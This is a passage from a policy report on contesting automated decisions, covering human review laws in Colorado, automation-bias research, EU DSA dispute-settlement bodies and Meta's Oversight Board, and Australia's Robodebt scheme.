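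But the three markets differ in other ways, including their patients, their treatments and how often the paperwork is incomplete. Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, and Kaiser reversed 40%, although both work under the same automatic review. The 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so the fall from 81% in 2024 to 67% does not show that Medicare Advantage insurers have become stricter. A fair test would be to switch on automatic review for a random half of the cases in a single programme.

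For most deployers, it makes sense to combine reminders and prefilled forms with automatic review. Reminders and prefilled forms cost so little that they are worth using for almost any decision. Automatic review is worth its cost where mistakes do serious harm or the error rate is high, and in those cases people may also be too ill, poor or frightened to appeal.

### The objection that easy appeals invite abuse

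Making appeals easier also attracts people with no case. Suppose simpler forms raise the appeal rate from 20% to 30% among the wrongly treated, but from 1% to 4% among everyone else. The deployer now has to review 53,000 appeals instead of 19,500. This helps 5,000 more people at an extra cost of $1.34 million, or $268 each, more than three times the $82 in the reminder example. The overturn rate falls from 51% to 28%, which a manager who opposes the simpler forms could present as proof that they invite baseless appeals. The change is still worth making if the average mistake costs a person more than $268.

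Most of those 38,000 unsuccessful appellants would be people who misunderstood a rule or reasonably wanted somebody to check the decision, not people abusing the process. Some abuse does occur, such as when credit repair firms dispute accurate debts in bulk. AI tools could increase its volume because they make appeals easier to write for honest and dishonest people alike.

The Digital Services Act lets platforms warn people who frequently submit obviously unfounded complaints, then temporarily suspend the processing of their complaints. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms imposed 1.65 million such suspensions, according to Maynard. YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them, and all the other very large platforms together imposed about 137,000. YouTube decided 7 million complaints in the same period, so it imposed roughly one suspension for every five complaints it decided.

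YouTube's low reversal rate of 9.6% could mean that it attracts unusually many bad complaints, or that it rejects complaints too readily and then counts the rejections against the people who complained. Telling which is true would require an independent check of a sample of the rejected complaints. Even at that rate, YouTube reversed about 670,000 decisions in those six months, so people who appealed there still had a real chance of success.

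Some defences against abuse do less harm to honest appellants. A deployer can merge duplicate appeals, limit how many one person may have open at once, and put a frequent complainer's next appeal at the back of the queue instead of refusing to read it. A refundable fee would also deter frivolous appeals, but $20 deters a person who has just lost her benefits much more than it deters a spammer who earns thousands of dollars. If a deployer does block someone, it should still accept an appeal against a decision with serious consequences, such as the closure of her account, because a person who has filed frivolous complaints may still have a valid one.

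## Reconsideration by a human reviewer

Human review is reconsideration of an automated decision by a person with the authority, information and time to change it. An appeal achieves little if the reviewer only glances at the software's answer and confirms it. Such cursory review is much cheaper for deployers, so lawmakers have begun to specify what a reviewer has to do.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits, but not to content moderation. When software materially influences a refusal, the person can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must be trained for the review. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. She must also have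 enough information to understand that output, including its intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. The definition does not specify how much time she must have for the review.

### Colorado's conditions on hard cases

An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), since revised, included examples that show how demanding the conditions can be. In one, software predicts that a tenant is unlikely to pay her rent, and the property company refuses to renew her lease. Her file lists violations of the rental agreement but omits the investigations that cleared her of some of them. Running the software again would not help, because it would still lack those findings. The reviewer has to read the evidence the tenant sends. But the Act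 only requires the reviewer to consider "available" evidence, so if a former landlord has the proof, a hurried reviewer may decide that it is unavailable.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules by master's student Kerry Thornhill, gives an example in which the reviewer's training matters. An employer turns down an applicant because her record shows four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve. Suppose she had also done the same work freelance for a year. A reviewer who knows only the software can confirm that four is less than twelve, but has to know the job to decide whether the freelance year counts.

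The information condition is hardest to meet when the software itself is broken. In another of the draft's examples, a tenant has no violations, has always paid on time, and all her data are correct, but the software still predicts that she won't pay. The reviewer knows how the system is supposed to work, so she suspects a malfunction. This malfunction is fairly easy to spot. In Arkansas, even a reviewer with a good description of the home care algorithm would have had no reason to suspect that the installed version ignored diabetes problems.

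An outsider can't easily tell whether a reviewer defaults to the software's output, because a careful reviewer who agrees with it gives the same answer as one who never looked at the case. In the draft's example, a store's software refuses a shopper a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked, sees that her credit score is below the cut-off, and upholds the refusal without examining anything else. If a stranger's debt had lowered her score, this review would miss it. The shopper could have the debt corrected and then ask for reconsideration, but she would have to discover it first. The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, but a reviewer who reversed every third case without reading it would also produce many full reversals. A deployer could learn more by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many its reviewers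 catch.

A reviewer's formal authority can be useless if using it leads to a bad appraisal. The draft therefore barred upper management from steering reviewers and required protection from retaliation. It also called for a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did, "whenever feasible". That may not be feasible for a landlord with one manager and one assistant.

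Businesses objected to this much detail. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the statute requires only a trained person with the authority to override. That reading leaves out three of the four conditions. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November give deployers 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review, but a court order has paused enforcement of the law.

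### When human involvement is only symbolic

Courts and regulators must also decide whether a person was really involved in the original decision, because some laws apply only if no one was. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules on automated decisions do not apply to a business if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This gives businesses there a strong reason to overstate how involved their staff are.

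Uber closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. Uber said that specialist employees had looked at the cases and agreed on each closure. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and nobody had given the drivers a proper hearing. The appeal court concluded that the human contribution was little more than a symbolic act, so it treated the closures as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and Uber owed the drivers an explanation.

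On the same day, the appeal court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, and ordered it to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". A lower court had already found that Ola's software docked a driver's pay for invalid trips without any human involvement. Both companies had the records of what their staff and software did, so it makes sense that they, rather than the drivers, had to produce them.

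Colorado's August draft would have required deployers to keep such records for every review, including timestamps and the reviewer's identity, training, available evidence and written reasons. In Michigan, such a record could have settled whether an employee or the software decided Hyon Pak's case.

Colorado's adopted rules also put the burden on the deployer. Staney reports that if a manager sees a candidate's score before deciding, the law presumes that the score influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this by showing, for example, that the manager independently analysed other substantial information and had enough time to do so, or that the employer has sometimes decided against the software. Crenshaw complained that an earlier draft would penalise software for being accurate, because its presumption applied when the decision matched the output. The complaint has some merit, since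 agreement alone doesn't prove influence. But only the employer can show what else the manager read.

### How well people correct software

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do the oversight the policies assign to them. Green also argued that the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the employee who failed to catch the fault. Green wanted agencies to provide evidence in advance that the algorithm was suitable and that the proposed oversight would work.

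Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating after a correct suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors, and they departed from about 18% of the correct suggestions. Whether such a reviewer does more good than harm depends on how many of the decisions in front of her are wrong. Let w be that share, s the share of wrong decisions she corrects, and f the share of correct decisions she spoils. She reduces the number of errors when:

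w × s > (1 − w) × f, or w > f / (s + f)

If a reviewer corrects 46% of the wrong decisions she sees and reverses 18% of the correct ones, more than 28% of the decisions she reviews must be wrong for her to correct more errors than she makes. In the earlier example of a deployer with a million adverse decisions, 51% of the appealed decisions were wrong, so in 1,000 appeals she would correct 235 errors and make 88. Only 4.1% of the decisions that nobody appealed were wrong, so in 1,000 of those she would correct 19 errors and make 173. Automatic review of every refusal therefore requires much better reviewers than appeals do, or a rule that they reverse a decision only on clear evidence. However, counting both kinds of error equally understates the value of her reviews, because paying a benefit to someone who narrowly fails to qualify usually does less harm than refusing someone who needs it.

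Hearing an appeal also differs from rating an image, because the appellant can point to the mistake. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Compared with that baseline, combining them tended to help when the people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt when they did worse. This suggests giving reviewers evidence that the software lacked, instead of asking them to examine the same file more closely.

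*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers encouraging evidence for human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to show wrong scores for some calls. The workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

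Newer experiments show that reviewers are much worse at resisting biased advice. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose among job candidates of different races. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it in up to about 90% of cases. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, found that 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one in a hiring and lending experiment.

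Even careful reviewers can miss bias in automated recommendations, because each recommendation can look reasonable and the bias may be visible only across hundreds of cases. An employer that relies on individual appeals to catch discrimination will therefore probably miss it.

### What appellants want from a review

In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) had people choose between review procedures that differed in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. When they explained which procedure was fairest, they mentioned dignity and having somebody fully understand their situation, as well as the likelihood of winning. A reviewer who only checks that the software ran properly is unlikely to gain that understanding, so these answers support a fresh decision on all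 the evidence, with some contact between the appellant and the reviewer.

The value of a human reviewer is less clear without that contact. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people versions of a loan decision. Participants thought the procedure was fairer if the applicant could contest the result, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Both studies used imagined decisions, and someone who has just lost her home care might be more concerned with getting it back than with who restores it.

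A review also has to take little of the appellant's time and money. Lyons, Velloso and Miller analysed submissions on Australia's 2019 AI ethics framework and reported in an article for the University of Melbourne that submitters acknowledged that people differ in their ability to contest a decision, which is a reason to make the process as clear and accessible as possible. A video hearing gives people more contact than a form does but may cost them a morning's pay. An optional ten-minute phone call would suit many of them better.

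### How many reviewers it takes

Many of those who made the Australian submissions wanted a human to review decisions, but Lyons, Velloso and Miller worried that this could be far too much work. Suppose a deployer receives 1,000,000 appeals a year, a reviewer works 1,500 hours a year, and each hour costs $60 including overheads.

| Time per appeal | Hours a year | Reviewers | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
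| 1 minute | 16,667 | 11 | $1 million |
| 10 minutes | 166,667 | 111 | $10 million |
| 40 minutes | 666,667 | 444 | $40 million |
| 2 hours | 2,000,000 | 1,333 | $120 million |

For a large company, 111 reviewers is a manageable number. By Maynard's count, very large platforms together decided about 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 10,000 reviewers.

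Deployers are therefore tempted to spend less time on each case, and they can easily hide this because the number of decided appeals stays the same. Suppose half the appellants are right, and that cutting reviews from ten minutes to five reduces the share of errors that reviewers correct from 70% to 50%. The deployer saves $5 million, and 100,000 people who would have won now lose, so it saves $50 for each lost remedy. If the average mistake costs a person $500, the harm is ten times the savings, but the deployer doesn't bear it.

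A better way to save time is to spend less of it on simple appeals and more on difficult ones. If 900,000 of the appeals are simple enough to review in three minutes each, the same 111 reviewers can spend 73 minutes on each of the other 100,000. This requires sorting the appeals correctly, and appellants should be able to object if theirs is misclassified.

The calculation also assumes that appeals arrive evenly. If a shared fault produces 200,000 extra appeals, eleven spare reviewers spending ten minutes on each would need two years to clear them. The deployer should then fix the fault instead of reading the appeals one at a time.

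Colorado requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could excuse a deployer that has too few reviewers. The August draft required a deployer claiming this excuse to prove with specific evidence that review was not commercially reasonable. The factors included the harm, its reversibility and the cost of review. The draft presumed that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. This approach seems a sensible way to ration reviewers' time, provided that deployers cannot cite a shortage they created.

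### Letting AI decide appeals

An AI reviewer could read a long letter in seconds, answer at any hour and apply the same standard to every case, from the first of the day to the last. If a filter closes someone's account by mistake, a correct answer within a minute may help them more than a human's answer six weeks later. A good AI reviewer might also make fewer mistakes than a tired person, given how often the radiologists in the mammography experiment followed wrong advice.

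The main danger of using an AI reviewer is that it repeats the original mistake. Suppose 10,000 appellants are right, and an AI reviewer would correct 90% of the errors, or 9,000, if it judged each case independently. If 6,000 of the errors come from a false record that the AI reviewer also relies on, it can correct at most 90% of the other 4,000, or 3,600. Human reviewers can rely on a false record too, but they can also phone someone. Appellants, or firms that write appeals for a fee, may learn which phrases make the AI more likely to grant an appeal and submit them in bulk. An AI reviewer also cannot give people the human contact that many of them want.

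One compromise is to let AI grant appeals but never reject them. If it correctly granted 400,000 of the million appeals, the 111 reviewers would have almost 17 minutes instead of 10 for each of the rest. The deployer would need to check a sample of the grants. This arrangement is attractive for most loan or benefit appeals because nobody loses an appeal without a person considering it. In content moderation, however, granting an appeal may affect a victim, and someone who reported a threat could reasonably object if software put it back online.

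Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. This applies to successful complaints as well as rejected ones. The article does not clearly require a person to read each complaint, so a platform might have an employee approve AI decisions in batches of five hundred. The Uber ruling concerned a different law, but its reasoning suggests that a good test is whether the employee knew enough about any one of those complaints to have decided it differently.

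Colorado is stricter about the reviewer's tools. Staney reports that under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" in the review. But the Colorado General Assembly's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. A reviewer with forty appeals to finish by evening could apparently still read an AI summary of the tenant's letters. If the summary omits the finding that cleared the tenant, the reviewer will uphold the refusal in good faith, so reviewers should at least have to open the originals before rejecting an appeal.

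## Independent review outside the organisation: disputes with social media platforms

Human reviewers usually work for the company whose decisions they check. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute with an online platform to an outside body without going to court. They can do this when a platform removes their post, suspends their account, or leaves up a post they reported. They can choose any body that a national regulator has certified for that kind of dispute, including one in another country.

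The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that a certified body must be independent of platforms and users, have the relevant expertise, and pay its members the same whoever wins. Users pay nothing or a small fee, and if they win, the platform covers all the fees. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but the body's decisions are not binding. A user who is still unhappy can sue.

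### One dispute from form to outcome

Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) includes the case of a Czech photographer whose artistic nude Facebook had removed. The photographer submitted a dispute in December 2025. Users do this by opening an account on the centre's website and filling in a short form. Staff check that the centre covers the subject (it doesn't take disputes about copyright or hacked accounts, for example), then ask the platform for the content.

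In this case the reviewers could see the photograph and compared it with Meta's nudity policy. Both nipples were blurred, as the policy requires, so the centre told Meta and the photographer that Meta should restore the picture, but only for adults. Meta did so in March 2026. The centre assesses whether a platform followed its own rules, so a photographer who objected to the blurring rule itself would probably have lost.

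If Meta had sent nothing for 30 days, the centre could have made a default decision, which favours the user and is made without anyone reviewing the content. If the disputed post is still online, staff can review it through the user's link even if the platform has sent nothing. They cannot do this for a deleted photograph or a suspended account.

### Winning by default

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, taking an average of 65 days each. Users won 88% of them, but most of those wins were defaults, decided without reviewers seeing the content. Defaults made up 72% of all decisions. In the other 2,907 cases, reviewers saw the content and overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

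| What the platform did | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Left up a reported post | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The centre does worst on account suspensions, where people often have the most to lose. If 35% of the roughly 5,000 suspensions that nobody reviewed were also wrong, about 1,750 people lost their accounts unfairly and received the same default decision as the 3,250 who did not. The true share could well be higher than 35%, because a platform may be more willing to send a post for review when it plainly broke the rules.

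The 59% also depends on who complains. Three campaign groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium submitted more than a third of the disputes in which reviewers saw the content. They challenged platforms' decisions to leave posts up, and won 68% of the time. Without them, the overturn rate drops to roughly 54%. The overturn rate has since risen from 59% to 74% for the year to September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). That may partly reflect a different mix of disputes. Fraud and scams became the largest category in the second half of that year, and the centre had overturned 80% of platforms' decisions in its early rulings on scam posts.

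The centre received 43,000 disputes in that year, many more than before but still very few compared with the number of appeals that platforms reject. On Maynard's figures, very large platforms turned down about 27.6 million complaints in the second half of 2025, and the centre received roughly one dispute for every 1,300 of those. The comparison is crude, because other bodies also take disputes and some of the complaints concern shopping sites that the centre doesn't cover. But the use of Article 21 would have to grow enormously to affect how many people remedies reach across content moderation as a whole.

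### When the platform ignores the decision

In March 2026 the media charity International Media Support complained about a TikTok video in which somebody had used AI to put a false voiceover on a newsreader's report about the war in Ukraine. The centre decided that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April.

The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the three campaign groups' cases, and it knows of only a handful that they carried out. In the other cases the platform either rejected the decision or did not reply. Default decisions are even easier to ignore because they don't identify any mistake, so they give a platform that believes it was right to suspend an account no reason to reconsider. If the platform ignores the decision, the user still can't open her account, even though she won the dispute.

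User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, has better figures on what happens after a decision because it routinely asks platforms. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that 84.4% of its concluded proceedings in 2025 went against the platform. They also report that complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% across Meta's platforms, either because the platform gave in early or because it carried out a decision in their favour. A Facebook user could therefore be very likely to win her dispute but still be unlikely to get her post restored.

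Default decisions also inflate the 84.4% figure. In cases where the platform was supposed to send the restricted content, User Rights made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those favoured the complainant. Where it did a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1% of the time. That is still high, but like any overturn rate, it is not an error rate.

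More than a third of completed cases at User Rights ended with the platform changing its decision before any ruling. At one platform this happened in more than half of cases, and at another in about 2%. This is probably the best outcome for the user, since it is quick and she actually gets the remedy. These reversals also suggest that much of the value of an outside body comes from making somebody at the platform reconsider the decision.

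Most of this evidence comes from the dispute bodies themselves. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. The bodies have no obvious reason to understate how often platforms comply, but they have reasons to blame platforms for the failures. *Rights Without Reach* (2025) reports a test of the process from the complainant's side by the German campaign group HateAid. It covers April 2024 to July 2025, when most of the bodies were new. HateAid's lawyers selected 301 posts that were very probably illegal, and the group reported them, made 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to four dispute bodies. Platforms ultimately removed only 57% of the posts, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission by a member of the European Parliament. Proceedings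 also often went more than 90 or 180 days without a decision. HateAid's sample is small and it chose the posts itself, so the 57% is not a general removal rate, but the delays show that the bodies can be slow as well.

### The platforms' objections

YouTube's main objection was privacy. In the first ten months of Appeals Centre Europe, YouTube sent it no content, and the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about the site. A YouTube spokesperson replied that the centre had not set up the safeguards YouTube needed before sharing users' data, according to the news report *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The concern is fair in principle, because a suspended account may contain private messages or other people's photographs. The two organisations have since signed a data-sharing agreement. But the centre asked YouTube's owner, Google, for more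 than 850 pieces of content between October 2025 and September 2026 and says it received two. Privacy can't easily explain the missing content any more, at least for disputes the agreement covers.

Platforms also argue that many disputes fall outside the law. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by ten certified bodies, reproduces some of their replies. Platforms often reply that they acted on a user's behaviour, whereas Article 21 covers only decisions about information the user shared. The bodies accept this argument for someone who spreads malware or runs many accounts to inflate a post's popularity. But platforms also use it for people suspended after several posts broke the rules. These users' "behaviour" consists entirely of posting, and accepting the argument would deny the right to a review to the people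 platforms punish most heavily.

A platform may also refuse a review because the restriction has expired. On 25 November a user posted about a candidate in an election on 1 December. The platform took the post down the next day and put it back on 3 December. When the user complained to a dispute body, the platform refused to take part because there was nothing left to dispute. But a ruling could still remove a strike from her account, and without a ruling the platform never has to find out whether it made a mistake. If expiry ended every dispute, a platform could avoid review by keeping its suspensions short.

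YouTube maintains that the Act doesn't cover comments on its videos. Other platforms have turned users away because platform records placed them outside the EU, sometimes without giving any evidence about the particular user. Platforms also often raise practical obstacles, saying they can't find the post or sometimes insisting on a contract before they cooperate. The Austrian body, RTR, found that about 44% of its admissible cases were hindered by one platform's complicated onboarding process, which a company that handles millions of complaints could presumably simplify.

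The dispute bodies also have a financial interest in a wider scope, because they depend on fees from platforms and want to be paid for default decisions too. This doesn't make their reading of the law wrong, but it is a good reason to have a regulator or court settle the question.

So far regulators have done little about it. Platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the Commission spent 2026 discussing best practices and had not finished by mid-November. On 30 November the Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to make it easier to report illegal content and to complain to Meta itself. Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to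 Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). That should help people who used to give up before reaching it. But Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, points out that unjustified account suspensions remain unsolved, and those are the disputes in which Meta has sent outside reviewers the least content. The Appeals Centre had received content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram.

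### Few cases and broad rulings: Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up its own outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020. The Board chooses a small number of cases from a very large pool of appeals. Meta has promised to carry out the Board's ruling on each post it reviews unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but doesn't have to accept them.

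One of the Board's first cases concerned a Brazilian woman's Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer. Software had removed it because the pictures showed nipples, although the rules allowed them in this context. After the Board picked the case, the company restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the Board heard the case anyway. In January 2021 it recommended that the company improve its software to stop flagging such posts, and tell users when software had removed their content. If the Board had accepted the company's argument, the filter would have gone on removing other people's posts.

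Unlike the Oversight Board, the Appeals Centre takes every eligible dispute, but it rules only on the post in front of it and adds no general observations about policy. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes, most of them about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had never assessed. These cases seem to reflect a shared fault, but the centre asks in each ruling only for the removal of one post. Hughes (2026), who runs the Appeals Centre and was the founding director of the Oversight Board, argues in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the decisions still matter when researchers and regulators look at them together. The argument is reasonable, and the centre has sent the three groups' cases to European regulators, but the Board can put a recommendation directly to the company that owns the filter.

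Copying the Board and dropping individual disputes would be a mistake, though. The Board would almost certainly never have chosen the Czech photographer's case. Meta also agreed to the Board's powers voluntarily, and they cover only Meta's services, whereas Article 21 applies to TikTok and YouTube whether or not they agree. A dispute body could combine the two approaches by publishing a general finding whenever, say, twenty similar disputes have had the same outcome, and requiring the platform to respond.

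### Choices for anyone designing an outside reviewer

Making decisions binding would be the most direct way to ensure that people who win their disputes get a remedy, but a body with binding powers needs slower, more expensive procedures, closer to a court's. It would also have to hear from more people. When somebody complains about a post the platform left up, the person who wrote it isn't a party to the dispute, and it would be unfair to order its removal without letting them respond. As a compromise, the ODS Network proposes that the platform must follow a well-reasoned decision unless it has a compelling reason specific to that case, beyond disagreeing with the outcome. This would keep the procedure simple and still let a platform refuse when the body has made a clear error.

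The rules for when a platform sends nothing matter even more. Suppose the platform pays €100 for each decision, and finding the content takes €20 of an employee's time. If the fee is the same whether or not it sends the content, the platform saves €20 per case by sending nothing. Raising the fee to €150 when the platform defaults by sending nothing would make it €30 cheaper to send the content. The extra €50 should probably go to the regulator, because a dispute body that kept it would earn more by declaring defaults quickly.

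Fees can distort rulings in the same way. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), an Irish body that opened in September, announced that platforms will pay the costs of decisions that go against them. A body that earned money only when users won would have a reason to rule for them, even if its reviewers' salaries didn't depend on the outcome. Charging the platform for every dispute avoids this, but then a platform pays even when it was right, and it will understandably resent paying for hopeless complaints. About half the disputes at both the Appeals Centre and User Rights are ineligible, so it helps to screen disputes for eligibility before any fee is due.

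A stricter default rule would restore the account automatically if the platform doesn't respond. On the figures above, that would return accounts to 1,750 people who should never have lost them and to 3,250 who had broken the rules, some of them scammers. The platform could avoid restoring rule-breakers' accounts by sending the content, and most platforms would probably start doing so. But if a platform was slow, scammers' victims would be harmed, so automatic restoration seems too risky for fraud or threats and more suitable for cases such as a blurred nude.

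Either rule works better if everyone knows in advance what the platform has to send. The dispute bodies have drafted a list for each type of case. For a reported comment, it would include the rest of the thread and the video the comment was about, since "he deserved it" means something different under a football match than under footage of a stabbing. For an account suspended after several strikes, reviewers need each of the posts, but the Appeals Centre currently asks only for the last one. The ODS Network also wants platforms to keep the evidence for a permanent suspension for at least 360 days. Users have six months to complain to the platform first, and if it deleted the posts on the last day of that period, an outside reviewer would have nothing to examine.

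Finally, someone has to check whether the platform carried out the decision. Platforms must already publish the share of dispute bodies' decisions they implement, but users can't tell from a yearly percentage whether to keep waiting or go to court. A platform could report the result of each case to the user and the dispute body within, say, two weeks, with reasons for any refusal. This would take very little work, since the platform already knows whether it has restored an account. It would also let regulators see gaps like the one between TikTok and Meta at every dispute body, including those that now have to guess whether their decisions were carried out.

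## Finding and correcting everyone hit by the same fault: Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to unlawfully demand at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people who had received welfare benefits. People could appeal to a tribunal, whose decisions were binding, unlike those of the social media dispute bodies. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against the system, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the government kept sending the same kind of demand to others.

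### How averaging creates a debt

How much an Australian benefit recipient is paid depends on their earnings in each fortnight, which they report to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. The tax office had only totals for longer periods of work. The Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that Robodebt spread those totals evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

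Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. She truthfully reports zero. Her A$13,000 spread over 26 fortnights is A$500 a fortnight, so the system concludes that she hid A$500 of income every fortnight she was on benefit. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the full benefit is A$550 and that she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$100. With earnings of A$500 she would be entitled to only A$350, so the system calculates a debt of:

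13 × (550 − 350) = A$2,600

Robodebt averaged a person's annual income across fortnights. This gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work, and averaging can show a debt when they owe nothing. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

The system first sent her a letter asking her to confirm or update her income. If she didn't reply, or could no longer find payslips from several years earlier, it treated the average as her real income. The agency could then take money from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account. In effect, she had to disprove a debt for which the agency had no proper evidence.

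### Why successful appeals did not stop it

People who objected could ask the agency for an internal review. If they produced payslips, the agency replaced their averaged income with their real earnings. About 13,000 people had paid more than their recalculated debts. These reviews corrected the figures for people who had kept their records, but did not change how the agency calculated debts.

The next step was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which held first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. As the responsible minister, Shorten told Parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that tribunal members began to question averaging in 2016. By 30 May 2017, the tribunal had rejected it in about 29 decisions. If the agency disagreed, it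 could appeal to the second tier, which published its decisions.

The agency never did. Terry Carney, a law professor who had served on the tribunal for almost 40 years, pointed this out in AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), while the scheme was still running. He later told the University of Sydney (2023) that 220 first-tier rulings had gone against Robodebt and that the government had not informed all tribunal members of them. According to the law journal LSJ, the government also didn't mention the rulings when it pursued other debts before the tribunal. A member hearing an identical case a week later might have had to work out the law from scratch. The 220 rulings amounted to about one for every 2,000 people with an unlawful debt.

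Carney believes the government was deliberately avoiding a public ruling. Some officials saw the danger, and one warned in an internal email that leaving a "zero-debt" decision unappealed would "open up Pandora's box", the Goulburn Post reported. But the official who managed the appeals branch had not read an important 2017 ruling against averaging. She said that a branch of 40 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily (2023). That is 325 decisions per person, or fewer than two per working day. Even if the staff were too busy for that, one clerk recording why the agency lost each case could have noticed the pattern.

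The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, also reviewed the system in 2017. An analysis on Austaxpolicy criticised both this review and a parliamentary inquiry for not properly addressing whether the debts were lawful. According to a news report republished by the AI Incident Database, the department cited the review in the system's defence, saying that the system calculated debts accurately "when the required information is entered". This did not help people who could not supply the information.

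A court could have settled the question for everyone, but the government could end a lawsuit by giving the plaintiff what she wanted. Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, and the agency wiped her debt before a judge could rule. Deanna Amato's case survived, according to Carney, only because the government refused to pay interest on the money it had taken from her. On 27 November 2019, two and a half years after the 29 tribunal decisions, the government agreed to a court declaration that her debt was invalid. If the agency had raised debts at an even pace throughout the scheme, about 245,000 of the 433,000 people would have received theirs during those two and a half years.

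### Refunds, interest and compensation

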